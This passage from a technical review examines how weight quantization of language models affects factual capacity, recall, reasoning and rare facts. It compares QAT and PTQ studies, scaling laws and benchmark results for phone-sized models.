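Paudel and Sheshappanavar avoided the collapse by holding the learning rate at its peak for 90% of training and lowering it only over the last 10%, so the models spent about 23 exposures in the dangerous range instead of 230. For comparison, they also rounded full-precision models after training. The table shows the capacity of the 25-million-parameter models in bits per parameter.

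| Weights | Trained at this precision, standard schedule | Trained at this precision, short cooldown | Rounded after training with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.72 | 1.64 | – |
| 8-bit | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 4-bit | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| 3-bit | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Ternary | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

The short cooldown helped most at the lowest precisions. It also removed the decline with size, with ternary retention at 0.26, 0.24 and 0.25 for models of 10, 25 and 50 million parameters. Training the output head at a tenth of the usual learning rate also prevented the collapse in models trained from scratch.

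These results confirm the conjecture about QAT. A 4-bit model kept about 71% of the full-precision capacity with the short cooldown, compared with 8% with GPTQ. Round-to-nearest and AWQ did no better than GPTQ. Below 4 bits, every PTQ method the researchers tried scored exactly zero, which under their formula means the model's predictions about people were, overall, no better than guesses.

The 0.14 for 4-bit GPTQ is much lower than Allen-Zhu and Li's 0.7, possibly because Paudel and Sheshappanavar used the same grid as in their QAT runs, which also rounds the embedding table and output head to 4 bits. Both teams rounded models that were full of facts, which is probably the hardest case for PTQ.

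The losses that remain with a good schedule might come from the format. A weight stored in *b* bits can't hold more than *b* bits of information, so a ternary weight holds at most 1.58 bits, less than the 2 bits of facts that a full-precision weight can hold. A 2-bit weight could match full precision only if every bit stored facts, leaving nothing for grammar. Some loss at 2 bits is therefore unavoidable in a model that already holds as many facts as it can.

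The models in the table don't come close to these ceilings. With the short cooldown, the 4-bit, 3-bit and ternary models reached 31%, 30% and 26% of their ceilings. These similar shares suggest a limit that shrinks as the weights use fewer bits, but nobody has shown what causes it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also tried higher learning rates, longer training and other changes on the ternary models, and the capacity always peaked between 0.35 and 0.40.

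Research on language-modelling loss points to a similar limit. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models at 3 to 16 bits and found that a low-precision model performs like a full-precision one with fewer parameters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(1 - e^{-b/\gamma}\right)$$

Here γ is a constant fitted to the experiments. Each bit removed does more damage than the one before, so going from 4 bits to 3 is worse than going from 8 to 7. Paudel and Sheshappanavar calculate that this fit predicts a ternary retention of about 0.25, close to what they measured with the short cooldown. The agreement may be partly luck, since the prediction extends the fit below 3 bits, the lowest precision that Kumar and colleagues used in training.

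*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) draws the distinction between format and training more formally. It treats rounding the weights used for prediction as a loss of parameters, because this restricts what the model can represent. It treats rounding the calculations behind the training updates as a loss of data, because the same models remain possible but the good ones are harder to reach.

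It is still uncertain how much of the loss training can recover. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that, in models of only 60,000 parameters, ternary training worked best at a learning rate about ten times higher than the full-precision one. Studies that reuse the full-precision rate may therefore overstate the loss from ternary weights.

The safety argument can rely only on the limit set by the format. Developers have strong reasons to fix a training failure, and a short cooldown takes little compute, so a model's capacity could rise from one release to the next at the same bit-width.

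Phone makers usually start from a finished full-precision model instead of training at low precision from scratch. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this approach by taking a full-precision model that stored 1.68 bits per parameter and continuing its training with ternary weights. The model lost roughly 90% of its knowledge within 25 exposures, then relearned enough to reach about 0.4 bits per parameter, the same level as low-precision models trained from scratch. This fits Liu and colleagues' description of 2-bit QAT as reconstruction. If the same happens in phone models, the facts in a 2-bit model are largely those that came up again during QAT.

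### More facts in the same memory

Measured capacities can now replace the unknown *c*(*b*) in the earlier comparison of models that fill the same memory. With the short cooldown, a 4-bit model holds about 0.31 bits of facts for each bit of storage, compared with 0.11 for a full-precision model, so it could hold nearly three times as many facts in the same memory. The ternary model, allowing for its 4-bit embedding table and output head, could hold about twice as many as the full-precision model. These ratios leave out the small amount of memory used by the shared scales, and they depend on larger models keeping the same capacity per weight.

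Allen-Zhu and Li measured 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight after 4-bit GPTQ. At that rate, a 4-bit model with four times as many weights as the original would still hold more facts than the original does at 2 bits per weight. At Paudel and Sheshappanavar's figure of 0.14 bits, it would hold fewer. The way a developer quantizes can therefore determine whether compression increases the number of facts a phone can hold.

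### Small models trained on a lot of text

The amount of training may matter as well. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, applied GPTQ to more than 1,500 checkpoints, copies of models saved at different points in training. Most were from Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers measured how much quantization raised the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on ordinary web text. Small models trained on many tokens suffered most, and the pattern fitted a simple formula:

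$$\Delta \approx 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\, b^{5.50}}$$

Δ is the rise in loss, *D* the number of training tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *b* the number of bits. According to this formula, ten times as much training text makes Δ 3.4 times as large, while ten times as many parameters reduces it by about 40%. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies Δ by nearly five, and going from 4 to 2 multiplies it by about 45.

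The researchers think this happens because weights change a lot early in training, so a model at that stage tolerates small disturbances. Later changes are much finer, and rounding wipes them out. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models. They suggest that a model packs more information into its weights as it sees more data, so the same rounding error does more harm.

Phone models are small and heavily trained. Apple trained its 3-billion-parameter model on about 14 trillion tokens, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. That is nearly 4,700 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for making the best use of training compute is about 20. Among open models of similar size, Llama 3.2 3B was trained on 9 trillion tokens and Qwen3 4B on 36 trillion, according to a comparison in *EvoLM* (2025).

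For a model like Apple's, the formula predicts that 4-bit PTQ would raise the loss by about 0.5, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by roughly 40% on average. At 2 bits it predicts a rise of more than 20, which would make the model worse than picking tokens at random. The exact figure means little, but it shows why Apple didn't simply round its model to 2 bits. The 4-bit prediction is also unreliable, because the Pythia checkpoints were trained on at most 206 billion tokens, about 1/70 of Apple's total.

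*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) attributes the rise in quantization error to the learning rate rather than the amount of training text, and argues that earlier studies confused the two. In SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the error from 4-bit quantization rose early in training and then stayed almost level for trillions of tokens. It jumped only when the developers lowered the learning rate near the end. The researchers also trained a 160-million-parameter model on different amounts of text, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, and found that the quantization error was similar each time after the learning rate had come down.

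SmolLM3 is closer to a phone model in amount of training than any Pythia checkpoint is, which strengthens the objection. But developers normally lower the learning rate before they release a model, because this improves it at full precision. A finished phone model is therefore likely to be sensitive to rounding under either explanation. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reduced the damage by using higher learning rates or averaging several checkpoints, without training on less text.

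Longer training seems to raise quantization error less with QAT than with PTQ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, trained models of 74 to 594 million parameters with 4-bit weights. Going from 10 to 100 billion tokens raised the error by an average of 43%, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' formula gives a more than threefold increase for PTQ. Going from the smallest model to the largest cut the error by 51%. If their fitted scaling law held at larger scales, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would have an error only about a quarter larger than that of their largest model trained on 100 billion tokens.

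The finding about heavily trained models therefore applies most directly to PTQ builds, such as Arm's 4-bit version of Gemma 4 E2B, and is weaker evidence about the models that Apple and Google compress by QAT. It also concerns loss on ordinary text, which, like perplexity, is a weak check on recall.

### From 50 million parameters to 3 billion

Paudel and Sheshappanavar's largest model has about a sixtieth as many parameters as Apple's 2025 phone model, but there is some reason to expect the basic measurement to hold for larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li found nearly the same full-precision capacity across a 500-fold range of model sizes. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites evidence that small models trained on invented biographies store and use facts in much the same way as large language models.

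The late collapse is harder to extrapolate. It got worse with size under the standard schedule, but it depended on a value the model never learned, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar haven't tested whether ordinary text contains such values. Web pages are full of unpredictable details such as phone numbers and order codes. But when the invented calendar had 200 months instead of twelve, the model partly learned them and didn't collapse, so unpredictability alone may not be enough to cause the collapse.

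The share of facts a phone model loses to quantization also depends on how full the model is. In the standard-schedule experiments, ternary models of 25 and 50 million parameters kept 49% and 78% of the full-precision capacity when there were fewer people to learn, far more than under the full load. The world contains enough facts to fill a phone model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. But a model learns only what its training repeats often enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about other random people, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. A phone model trained on messy web text may therefore hold well under 2 bits of useful facts per parameter, and might then lose a smaller share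 of them to quantization.

A 2-bit weight also has four levels, while a ternary weight has three, so 2-bit models probably retain a share of full-precision capacity between the 0.24 of the ternary models and the 0.52 of the 3-bit ones. If full-precision weights hold 2 bits of facts each, a 3-billion-parameter model would hold 1.4 to 3.1 billion bits of facts at 2 bits per weight, instead of 6 billion.

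Apple's 20-billion-parameter model activates only some of its experts at a time, but this may reduce its capacity only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts per layer stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than ordinary models, even though they used less than a tenth of their parameters at once. With that reduction, 20 billion weights at 2 bits would hold roughly 7 to 16 billion bits of facts, more than the 3-billion-parameter model would hold at full precision.

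## Whether factual recall suffers more than reasoning and fluency

The capacity experiments measured how many facts a model loses, but not whether it loses other abilities as quickly. The comparison matters because developers lower a model's precision only as far as they can while keeping it working. If recall fails first, a phone model can write and reason well after losing many of its facts, whereas if reasoning fails first, a model that reasons well enough to ship probably has most of its facts too.

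Post-training quantization (PTQ) at 3 bits harms factual recall more than it harms fluency and simple commonsense reasoning. But most studies find that it harms multi-step reasoning at least as much as recall.

### A finding that changed between versions

The original evidence that recall suffers more came from Zhou and colleagues, who published scaling laws in August 2025 based on 384 GPTQ configurations of OPT models. They found that the models' ability to memorize knowledge was more sensitive to bit-width than their ability to use it.

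The later version of their paper uses newer models, with 251 configurations of Qwen3 and 42 of Llama-3, and divides the use of knowledge into application and reasoning. Its memorization tests, such as TriviaQA, aren't multiple choice. The application tests include MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The reasoning tests include GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts.

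For each ability, Zhou and colleagues fitted a power law:

$$-\ln(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{adj}}) = A\,N^{\alpha}\,(\log_2 b)^{\beta}\,(\log_2 C)^{\gamma}\,G^{\delta}$$

Acc<sub>adj</sub> is the model's accuracy adjusted for guessing, so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect score. *N* is the number of parameters, *b* the number of bits, *C* the number of calibration passages and *G* the group size. The left-hand side is zero for a perfect score and grows as the score falls. The exponent β measures sensitivity to precision. The more negative it is, the more the score falls when a bit is removed.

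| Ability | β in Qwen3 (95% interval) | β in Llama-3 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | −0.96 (−1.08 to −0.85) | −1.60 (−1.76 to −1.44) |
| Application | −0.98 (−1.10 to −0.86) | −1.46 (−1.66 to −1.27) |
| Reasoning | −1.36 (−1.52 to −1.19) | −1.65 (−1.91 to −1.38) |

Reasoning is now the most sensitive ability. Suppose a Qwen3 model has an adjusted score of 50% on both memorization and reasoning at 4 bits. At 3 bits, the law predicts 42% for memorization and 39% for reasoning. For Llama-3, it predicts nearly the same score for both, 37% and 36%.

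The 2025 finding therefore doesn't hold. In Qwen3, memorization and application are equally sensitive to precision. In Llama-3, memorization is slightly more sensitive than application, but the intervals overlap. Zhou and colleagues changed both the models and the categories, so it is hard to tell which change reversed the result.

Zhou and colleagues now describe memorization as the ability most sensitive to calibration data, but the effect is small. In Qwen3, going from 8 calibration passages to 1,024 would raise a memorization score of 50% to just under 52%. The memorization law is also the least reliable of the three for larger models. Its predictions for Qwen3-32B, which they had left out of the fit, were off by an average of 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for the application law.

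They suggest that reasoning is fragile because rounding errors accumulate over a long chain of steps. This can explain only part of their result, because only one of their five reasoning tests, GSM8K, requires the model to write out an answer. The other four are multiple choice, and the testing software picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability, adjusted for length.

The share of its score that a model loses also depends on the starting score, with lower scores losing a larger share at the same exponent. Under this law, the 3-bit score is the 4-bit score raised to a power, about 1.25 for memorization and 1.37 for reasoning in Qwen3. A memorization score of 20% would fall to 13%, a loss of a third, while a reasoning score of 80% would fall to 74%, a loss of 8%. A small model that knows little trivia but is good at school mathematics could therefore lose a larger share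 of its recall than of its reasoning, even though the exponent for reasoning is steeper.

At 2 bits, the law no longer holds. Qwen3 models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost all three abilities, whatever the settings. In models with 4 billion or more, memorization and application recovered with small groups and enough calibration data, but reasoning did not. The fitted exponent for group size rose from about 0.06 to 0.60 for memorization. With that exponent, cutting the group size from 128 to 32 would raise a memorization score of 10% to about 37% and add roughly 0.4 bits per weight. The safety argument depends on the opposite pattern, in which reasoning recovers better than factual recall.

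### Factual recall at 4 bits

Recall on its own holds up fairly well at 4 bits. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 9,696 factual prompts, each with a one-item answer, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother. They quantized the models with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes, a software library that needs no calibration data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

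| Model | Full precision | 4-bit bitsandbytes | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.6 | 72.2 | 71.8 | – |

Apart from the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, the 4-bit models kept between 92% and 97% of their full-precision scores. At 8 bits, the Qwen models lost no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

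The collapse to 25.2% probably reflects a fault specific to that test rather than the loss of two thirds of the model's facts. Wang and colleagues gave the same models a second test, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model has to recall that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then his mother's name. On these two-step questions, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 23.3%, close to the original's 24.7%. On the second fact alone, it scored 45.2%, higher than the original's 40.5%. A model that had lost most of its facts could hardly score this close to the original.

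Llama-3-8B improved even more, from answering 4.5% of the two-step questions at full precision to 19.6% after 4-bit AWQ. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise may sometimes help a model recall facts. Rounding can't add facts to the weights, so the original model must have held many answers that it failed to produce. A low score on a recall test therefore doesn't prove that the facts are gone from the model.

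Wang and colleagues also report that smaller models in a family lose more when quantized, but their single-fact test supports this only weakly. With bitsandbytes and AWQ, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about 4% of its score and the 14-billion-parameter model lost about 3.6%.

For the Qwen models, the two-step test offers some evidence that recall is the weak point. AWQ cut the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the first fact from 35.2% to 24.7%, and on the second from 40.5% to 35.6%. Across the models and methods, accuracy on the full question closely followed accuracy on the first fact. A model can therefore fail a question that looks like a test of reasoning because it can't recall the first fact. But Wang and colleagues didn't test reasoning that needs little knowledge, such as arithmetic, so their results don't show whether quantization harms it less.

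### Knowledge and reasoning at 3 bits

The most direct comparison comes from the group behind the scaling laws. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested 76 quantized versions of ten models. They measured retention as the share of the full-precision model's score above chance that the quantized model keeps:

$$\text{Retention} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{quantized}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{chance}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{chance}}}$$

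Suppose quantization lowers a model's score on four-way multiple-choice questions from 65% to 50%. The model keeps 77% of its raw score. But guessing would give 25%, so the model keeps only 25 of its 40 points above chance, or 63%.

The table shows retention, in percent, for Qwen3 models quantized with GPTQ. The overall figures give equal weight to commonsense, knowledge and reasoning.

| Parameters | 4-bit overall | 3-bit commonsense | 3-bit knowledge | 3-bit reasoning | 2-bit overall |
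|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.8 | 55.3 | 15.5 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 80.7 | 70.2 | 39.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 billion | 95.4 | 85.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 billion | 95.9 | 89.5 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 98.1 | 93.7 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 8.4 |

The 4-billion-parameter model, about the largest size most phones can run, loses as much knowledge as reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, loses slightly more knowledge than reasoning, but the next smallest, with 1.7 billion, loses considerably more reasoning. At 2 bits, models of every size lose almost all of both abilities, so comparing the losses is not useful.

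The pattern holds in other model families. Zhou and colleagues also give 3-bit results for 25 combinations of model and method, covering Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Retention was lower for reasoning than for knowledge in 15 combinations and higher in the other 10. Average retention was 74% for knowledge, 70% for reasoning and 87% for common sense.

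How much a model loses depends much more on the quantization method than on whether the task tests knowledge or reasoning. In Llama-3-8B at 3 bits, knowledge retention was 34% with round-to-nearest, 58% with GPTQ, 71% with AWQ and 86% with SpQR, which stores the weights most sensitive to rounding at higher precision. Knowing that a phone runs a 3-bit model is therefore not enough to tell how much knowledge the model has lost.

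Zhou and colleagues attribute these differences to how strongly the rounding error disturbs the model's internal signals on each task. Their results cover only models that were not retrained after rounding. Correcting for chance also makes retention very sensitive to small changes when a model scores near chance. If a model scores 55% on yes-or-no questions at full precision, it is only 5 points above chance, so a 1-point change in its score moves its retention by 20 percentage points. Small models often score near chance on hard tests, so the rows for the two smallest Qwen3 models are less certain than they look.

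### Fluency and common sense

Commonsense retention was higher than both knowledge and reasoning retention in all 25 combinations. The commonsense tests include HellaSwag and WinoGrande, in which the model picks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. A model can do well on these tests with a general sense of language and everyday life. They come closer to measuring fluency than the other tests do, but they are multiple choice, so they don't show whether the model can write well.

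Paudel and Sheshappanavar's ternary models also lost far more of their fact capacity than would be expected from their perplexity, although the late collapse exaggerated the difference. Results from both PTQ and low-precision training therefore support the claim that recall suffers more than fluency.

Factual recall may not suffer more than fluency in every language. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger compared ways of compressing models on more than 40 datasets. When they quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ, its score on the English MMLU questions was 61.4% both before and after, but its score on a similar test in 14 languages fell from 56.0% to 49.3%. Both tests cover the same kind of knowledge, so much of the loss is probably in the model's command of the other languages. With AWQ, the multilingual score fell by less than 2 points.

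### Long chains of reasoning

Models that reason at length lose more accuracy at low precision, partly because they have more chances to make a mistake. Suppose quantization lowers a model's accuracy on each step of a problem from 99% to 98%. Its success rate falls by one percentage point on a one-step problem, but from 61% to 36% on a 50-step problem where every step has to be right. The effect is usually milder in practice because real models can correct some of their mistakes, but a large drop on long problems may still come from a small loss at each step.

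*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It compared their scores on six tests of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning with their scores on three "general" tests: HellaSwag, PIQA (which asks about everyday physical tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). At 3 bits, the average score fell further on the reasoning tests than on the general tests in nine of ten combinations of model and method.

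The gap between reasoning losses and general-test losses depended on the quantization method. Qwen3-4B lost 5.4 points on reasoning and 2.7 on general tests with GPTQ, but 26.8 and 3.3 with AWQ. The largest drop was on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where the score fell from 76.7% to 20.0% with AWQ. At 4 bits, most of the losses were small.

These samples were small, with 30 questions for AIME and 100 for each of the others. The fall on AIME from 23 correct answers to 6 is too large to be chance, but a 3-point change on MMLU-Pro could be. Some results are also odd, such as the improvement of another model, Phi-4, from 55% to 69% on a test of graduate-level science after 4-bit AWQ. The study can show that quantization harms long reasoning, but not that it harms recall less, because none of the nine tests measures closed-book recall.

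Lian and colleagues also found that quantized models produce longer reasoning. At 3 bits, Qwen3-4B's reasoning was 49% longer on average with GPTQ and 276% longer with AWQ, with more steps and more repetition. For coding problems, AWQ raised the average length from about 4,700 tokens to nearly 50,000. The extra length can cancel the speed gained from quantization. At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to finish one set of problems, against 285 seconds at full precision.

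Some of this apparent loss of reasoning comes from models failing to stop. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas et al., 2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters after GPTQ-style quantization to 2 bits. The models often repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. In some cases they had already found the right answer but kept checking it and never gave it.

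Alimaskina and colleagues then added software that detects a loop and either accepts an answer the model has already found or passes the problem to the full-precision model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised the smaller model's score from 17.2% to 74.2%. The gain overstates how much the 2-bit model could still do, because the full-precision model solved some of the problems. But it suggests that a model can retain considerable ability despite a low score.

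On some simpler tests, including PIQA and StrategyQA, the larger model finished its reasoning normally but got more answers wrong. Alimaskina and colleagues attribute these errors to mistaken facts, relations or commonsense cues. A short plan from the full-precision model made little difference on these tests, though it helped most where the reasoning had become unstable. This is some evidence that knowledge is harder to repair than reasoning. But Alimaskina and colleagues also suggest that the 2-bit model may have much the same knowledge as the original but apply it less well.

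### What each study counts as knowledge

In *UNICOMP*, von Rad and colleagues report that compression largely preserves factual recall while reasoning declines, the opposite of what the safety argument assumes. They call this a "knowledge bias". In Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits, GPTQ preserved 99.9% of the knowledge score and 81.2% of the reasoning score, while AWQ preserved 99.8% and 87.4%.

The finding depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B kept 99.1% of each score with GPTQ, and 99.0% of the first and 95.4% of the second with AWQ. Most of Llama's loss with GPTQ came from MATH-500, where its score fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. It kept 93% of its score on GSM8K, which has easier problems.

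The larger problem is that von Rad and colleagues measure "factual recall" only with multiple-choice questions, which require the model to recognize a fact, not produce it. Suppose a full-precision model gives Florence a probability of 60% as Dante's birthplace, and rounding lowers this to 20% while raising Rome to 25%. Asked where Dante was born, the quantized model answers Rome, but it may still choose Florence in a multiple-choice question whose options are Florence, Milan, Naples and Venice. A stable MMLU score therefore doesn't show that the model can still produce the facts without seeing answer options.

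MMLU also includes questions that a model can answer by calculating or by ruling out implausible options. Researchers classify it and other common tests differently, as the table shows.

| Test | Zhou and colleagues, scaling laws | Zhou and colleagues, 2026 retention study | von Rad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Memorization | Knowledge | Not used |
| MMLU | Application | Knowledge | Knowledge |
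| HellaSwag | Application | Commonsense | Knowledge |
| ARC-Easy (basic science) | Application | Commonsense | Knowledge |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | Reasoning | Reasoning | Knowledge |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning |

Whether factual recall suffers more than reasoning can depend on which tests count as reasoning. The 2026 retention study calls its commonsense tests "commonsense reasoning". If reasoning means those tests, a 3-bit Qwen3-4B keeps 85% of its reasoning and 66% of its knowledge, which supports the premise that recall suffers more. If reasoning means mathematics and multi-step questions, the model keeps 66% of both its reasoning and its knowledge.

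Losses on multiple-choice tests also look smaller when scores aren't corrected for chance, and Von Rad and colleagues don't correct theirs. They also tested pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. One pruning method cut Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 61.4% to 40.6%. The pruned model kept 66% of the raw score but only 43% of the score above the 25% expected from guessing.

Correcting for chance doesn't remove the gap between knowledge and reasoning scores at 4 bits, though. MMLU hardly moved, so it shows almost no loss with or without the correction. GPQA-Diamond, one of the reasoning tests, is also four-way multiple choice, and it fell from 33.3% to 28.3% with GPTQ. The correction lowers its retention from 85% to 39%, although neither figure is precise with scores this close to chance. Testing recognition instead of recall therefore explains the high knowledge scores better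 than the lack of a correction does.

### Calibration text and further training

The calibration text can greatly affect how much reasoning survives quantization. Lian and colleagues quantized Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ several times, changing only this text. The model's average accuracy was 28% with passages from Wikipedia and 65% with worked solutions to mathematics problems, compared with 73% at full precision. They used the worked solutions for their main PTQ experiments, so reasoning fell most there even though the calibration text favoured it. Zhou and colleagues used general web text for their scaling laws, which may have made reasoning look more fragile than it has to be.

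Lian and colleagues improved results further with DiscQuant, which they classify as a QAT method. It learns how to round each weight from the effect on the whole model's output. It reached 68% at 3 bits, with less extra reasoning text than any PTQ version. They argue that training on reasoning examples would help a low-bit model reason as the original does. A developer who retrains mostly on mathematics and code may therefore recover those abilities more fully than rare facts.

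Apple's results are the only ones here for a model that runs on phones. After QAT and recovery adapters, its 2025 2-bit on-device model improved by 1.5% on MMLU and fell by about 4.6% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. If MMLU measures knowledge and MGSM measures reasoning, this contradicts the premise that factual recall suffers more than reasoning.

But neither test isolates the ability in question. MMLU is multiple choice, and the fall on MGSM could reflect weaker command of some languages as well as weaker mathematics. The MMLU gain more likely came from the extra training or from chance than from rounding, which can't add knowledge. Apple compressed its server model to 3.56 bits by a different method and also gave it adapters. That model's scores fell on both tests, by 2.3% on MMLU and 2.7% on MGSM.

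Neither Apple nor Lian and colleagues report closed-book recall for their retrained models, so the comparison most relevant to phones is missing. The PTQ results give little reason to expect a model to lose most of its facts and still reason as well as before. A 3-bit model that keeps two thirds of its knowledge has probably also lost about a third of its reasoning, which a developer would notice. A phone model could still lose mainly facts if its maker gives the reasoning layers more bits, as Google appears to do in Gemma 4, or retrains the model on data that restores reasoning more than facts.

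The table lists the ability that fell most in each study.

| Study | Models | Bits | Method | Ability that fell most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, first version of the scaling laws | OPT | Several | GPTQ | Memorization, compared with use of knowledge |
| Zhou and colleagues, later version | Qwen3, Llama-3 | Mainly 3 and 4 | GPTQ | Reasoning, clearly in Qwen3 and barely in Llama-3 |
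| Zhou and colleagues, later version | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters or more | 2 | GPTQ with small groups and ample calibration data | Reasoning |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama-3 | 4 and 8 | GPTQ, AWQ, bitsandbytes | No comparison; recall usually lost 3–7% of its score at 4 bits |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 retention study | Ten models, 0.6–14 billion parameters | 3 | Round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, SpQR | Knowledge and reasoning about equally |
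| Lian and colleagues | Qwen3, Phi-4 | 3 | GPTQ, AWQ and two other PTQ methods | Long reasoning; no test of closed-book recall |
| Alimaskina and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion parameters | 2 | GPTQ-style | Long reasoning, often through loops; no test of closed-book recall |
| von Rad and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | GPTQ, AWQ | Reasoning, compared with multiple-choice knowledge |
| von Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | GPTQ, AWQ | Reasoning slightly with AWQ; no difference with GPTQ |
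| Apple, on-device model | About 3 billion parameters | 2 | QAT and adapters | Multilingual mathematics; MMLU rose |
| Apple, server model | Mixture of experts | 3.56 | Block compression and adapters | MMLU and multilingual mathematics about equally |

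## Whether rare facts are lost before common ones

Quantization could harm recall and reasoning about equally and still remove rare facts before common ones. The safety argument depends on rare facts being lost first, because it assumes that hazardous details are rare. Two tests seem to disagree about whether this happens. In one, the most obscure facts were lost first, while in the other, recall fell most for facts about moderately well-known subjects. The tests measure rarity and loss differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

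### Measures of rarity

The most direct measure of rarity is how often a fact appears in the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) used OLMo, an open model with public training data. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the model's chance of recalling it was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

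Document counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues are only estimates, because they miss some statements of a fact and include pages that don't state it. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, found that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns and forgets. When the fact appears in training also matters, and the names that texts use for its subject may matter too.

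Few developers publish their training data, so many studies estimate a fact's rarity from the popularity of its subject. PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, measures popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. But a famous subject can have obscure facts. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models recalled the names of prominent institutions and places 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

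*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a benchmark of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Its author, Bojie Li, set the tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if Qwen3 32B answers it correctly and Qwen2.5 7B does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six could answer. The tiers therefore measure how large a model has to be to know a fact, which is related to how rare the fact is but not the same. Four of the six landmarks are Qwen models, so a common fact missing from Qwen's training data would look obscure.

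A model's loss on a passage can also be used as a measure of rarity, on the assumption that unusual text is hard to predict. This is the least suitable measure for single facts. A page of part numbers has a high loss even if it contains nothing useful, and an article about an obscure village may have a low loss because most of its words are ordinary.

### Tiers of obscurity in 55 quantized models

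In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał ran Bojie Li's questions on 55 quantized versions of the open model Qwen3.6 27B. The versions came from two publishers of quantized models and from llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers.

Versions with 5 or more bits per weight scored the same as the original. Scores dropped at 3 bits and fell more steeply at 2. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.98 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the quantized model's probabilities for the next token differ from the original's. Migdał concludes from the curves for the separate tiers that the most obscure facts are lost first.

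The full-precision scores limit what we can conclude from that. The table gives them as percentages, along with *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* scores for models small enough to run on a phone.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 78.5 | 38 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 99 | 88 | 34 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
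| Gemma 3 4B | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | 88 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 81 | 48 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

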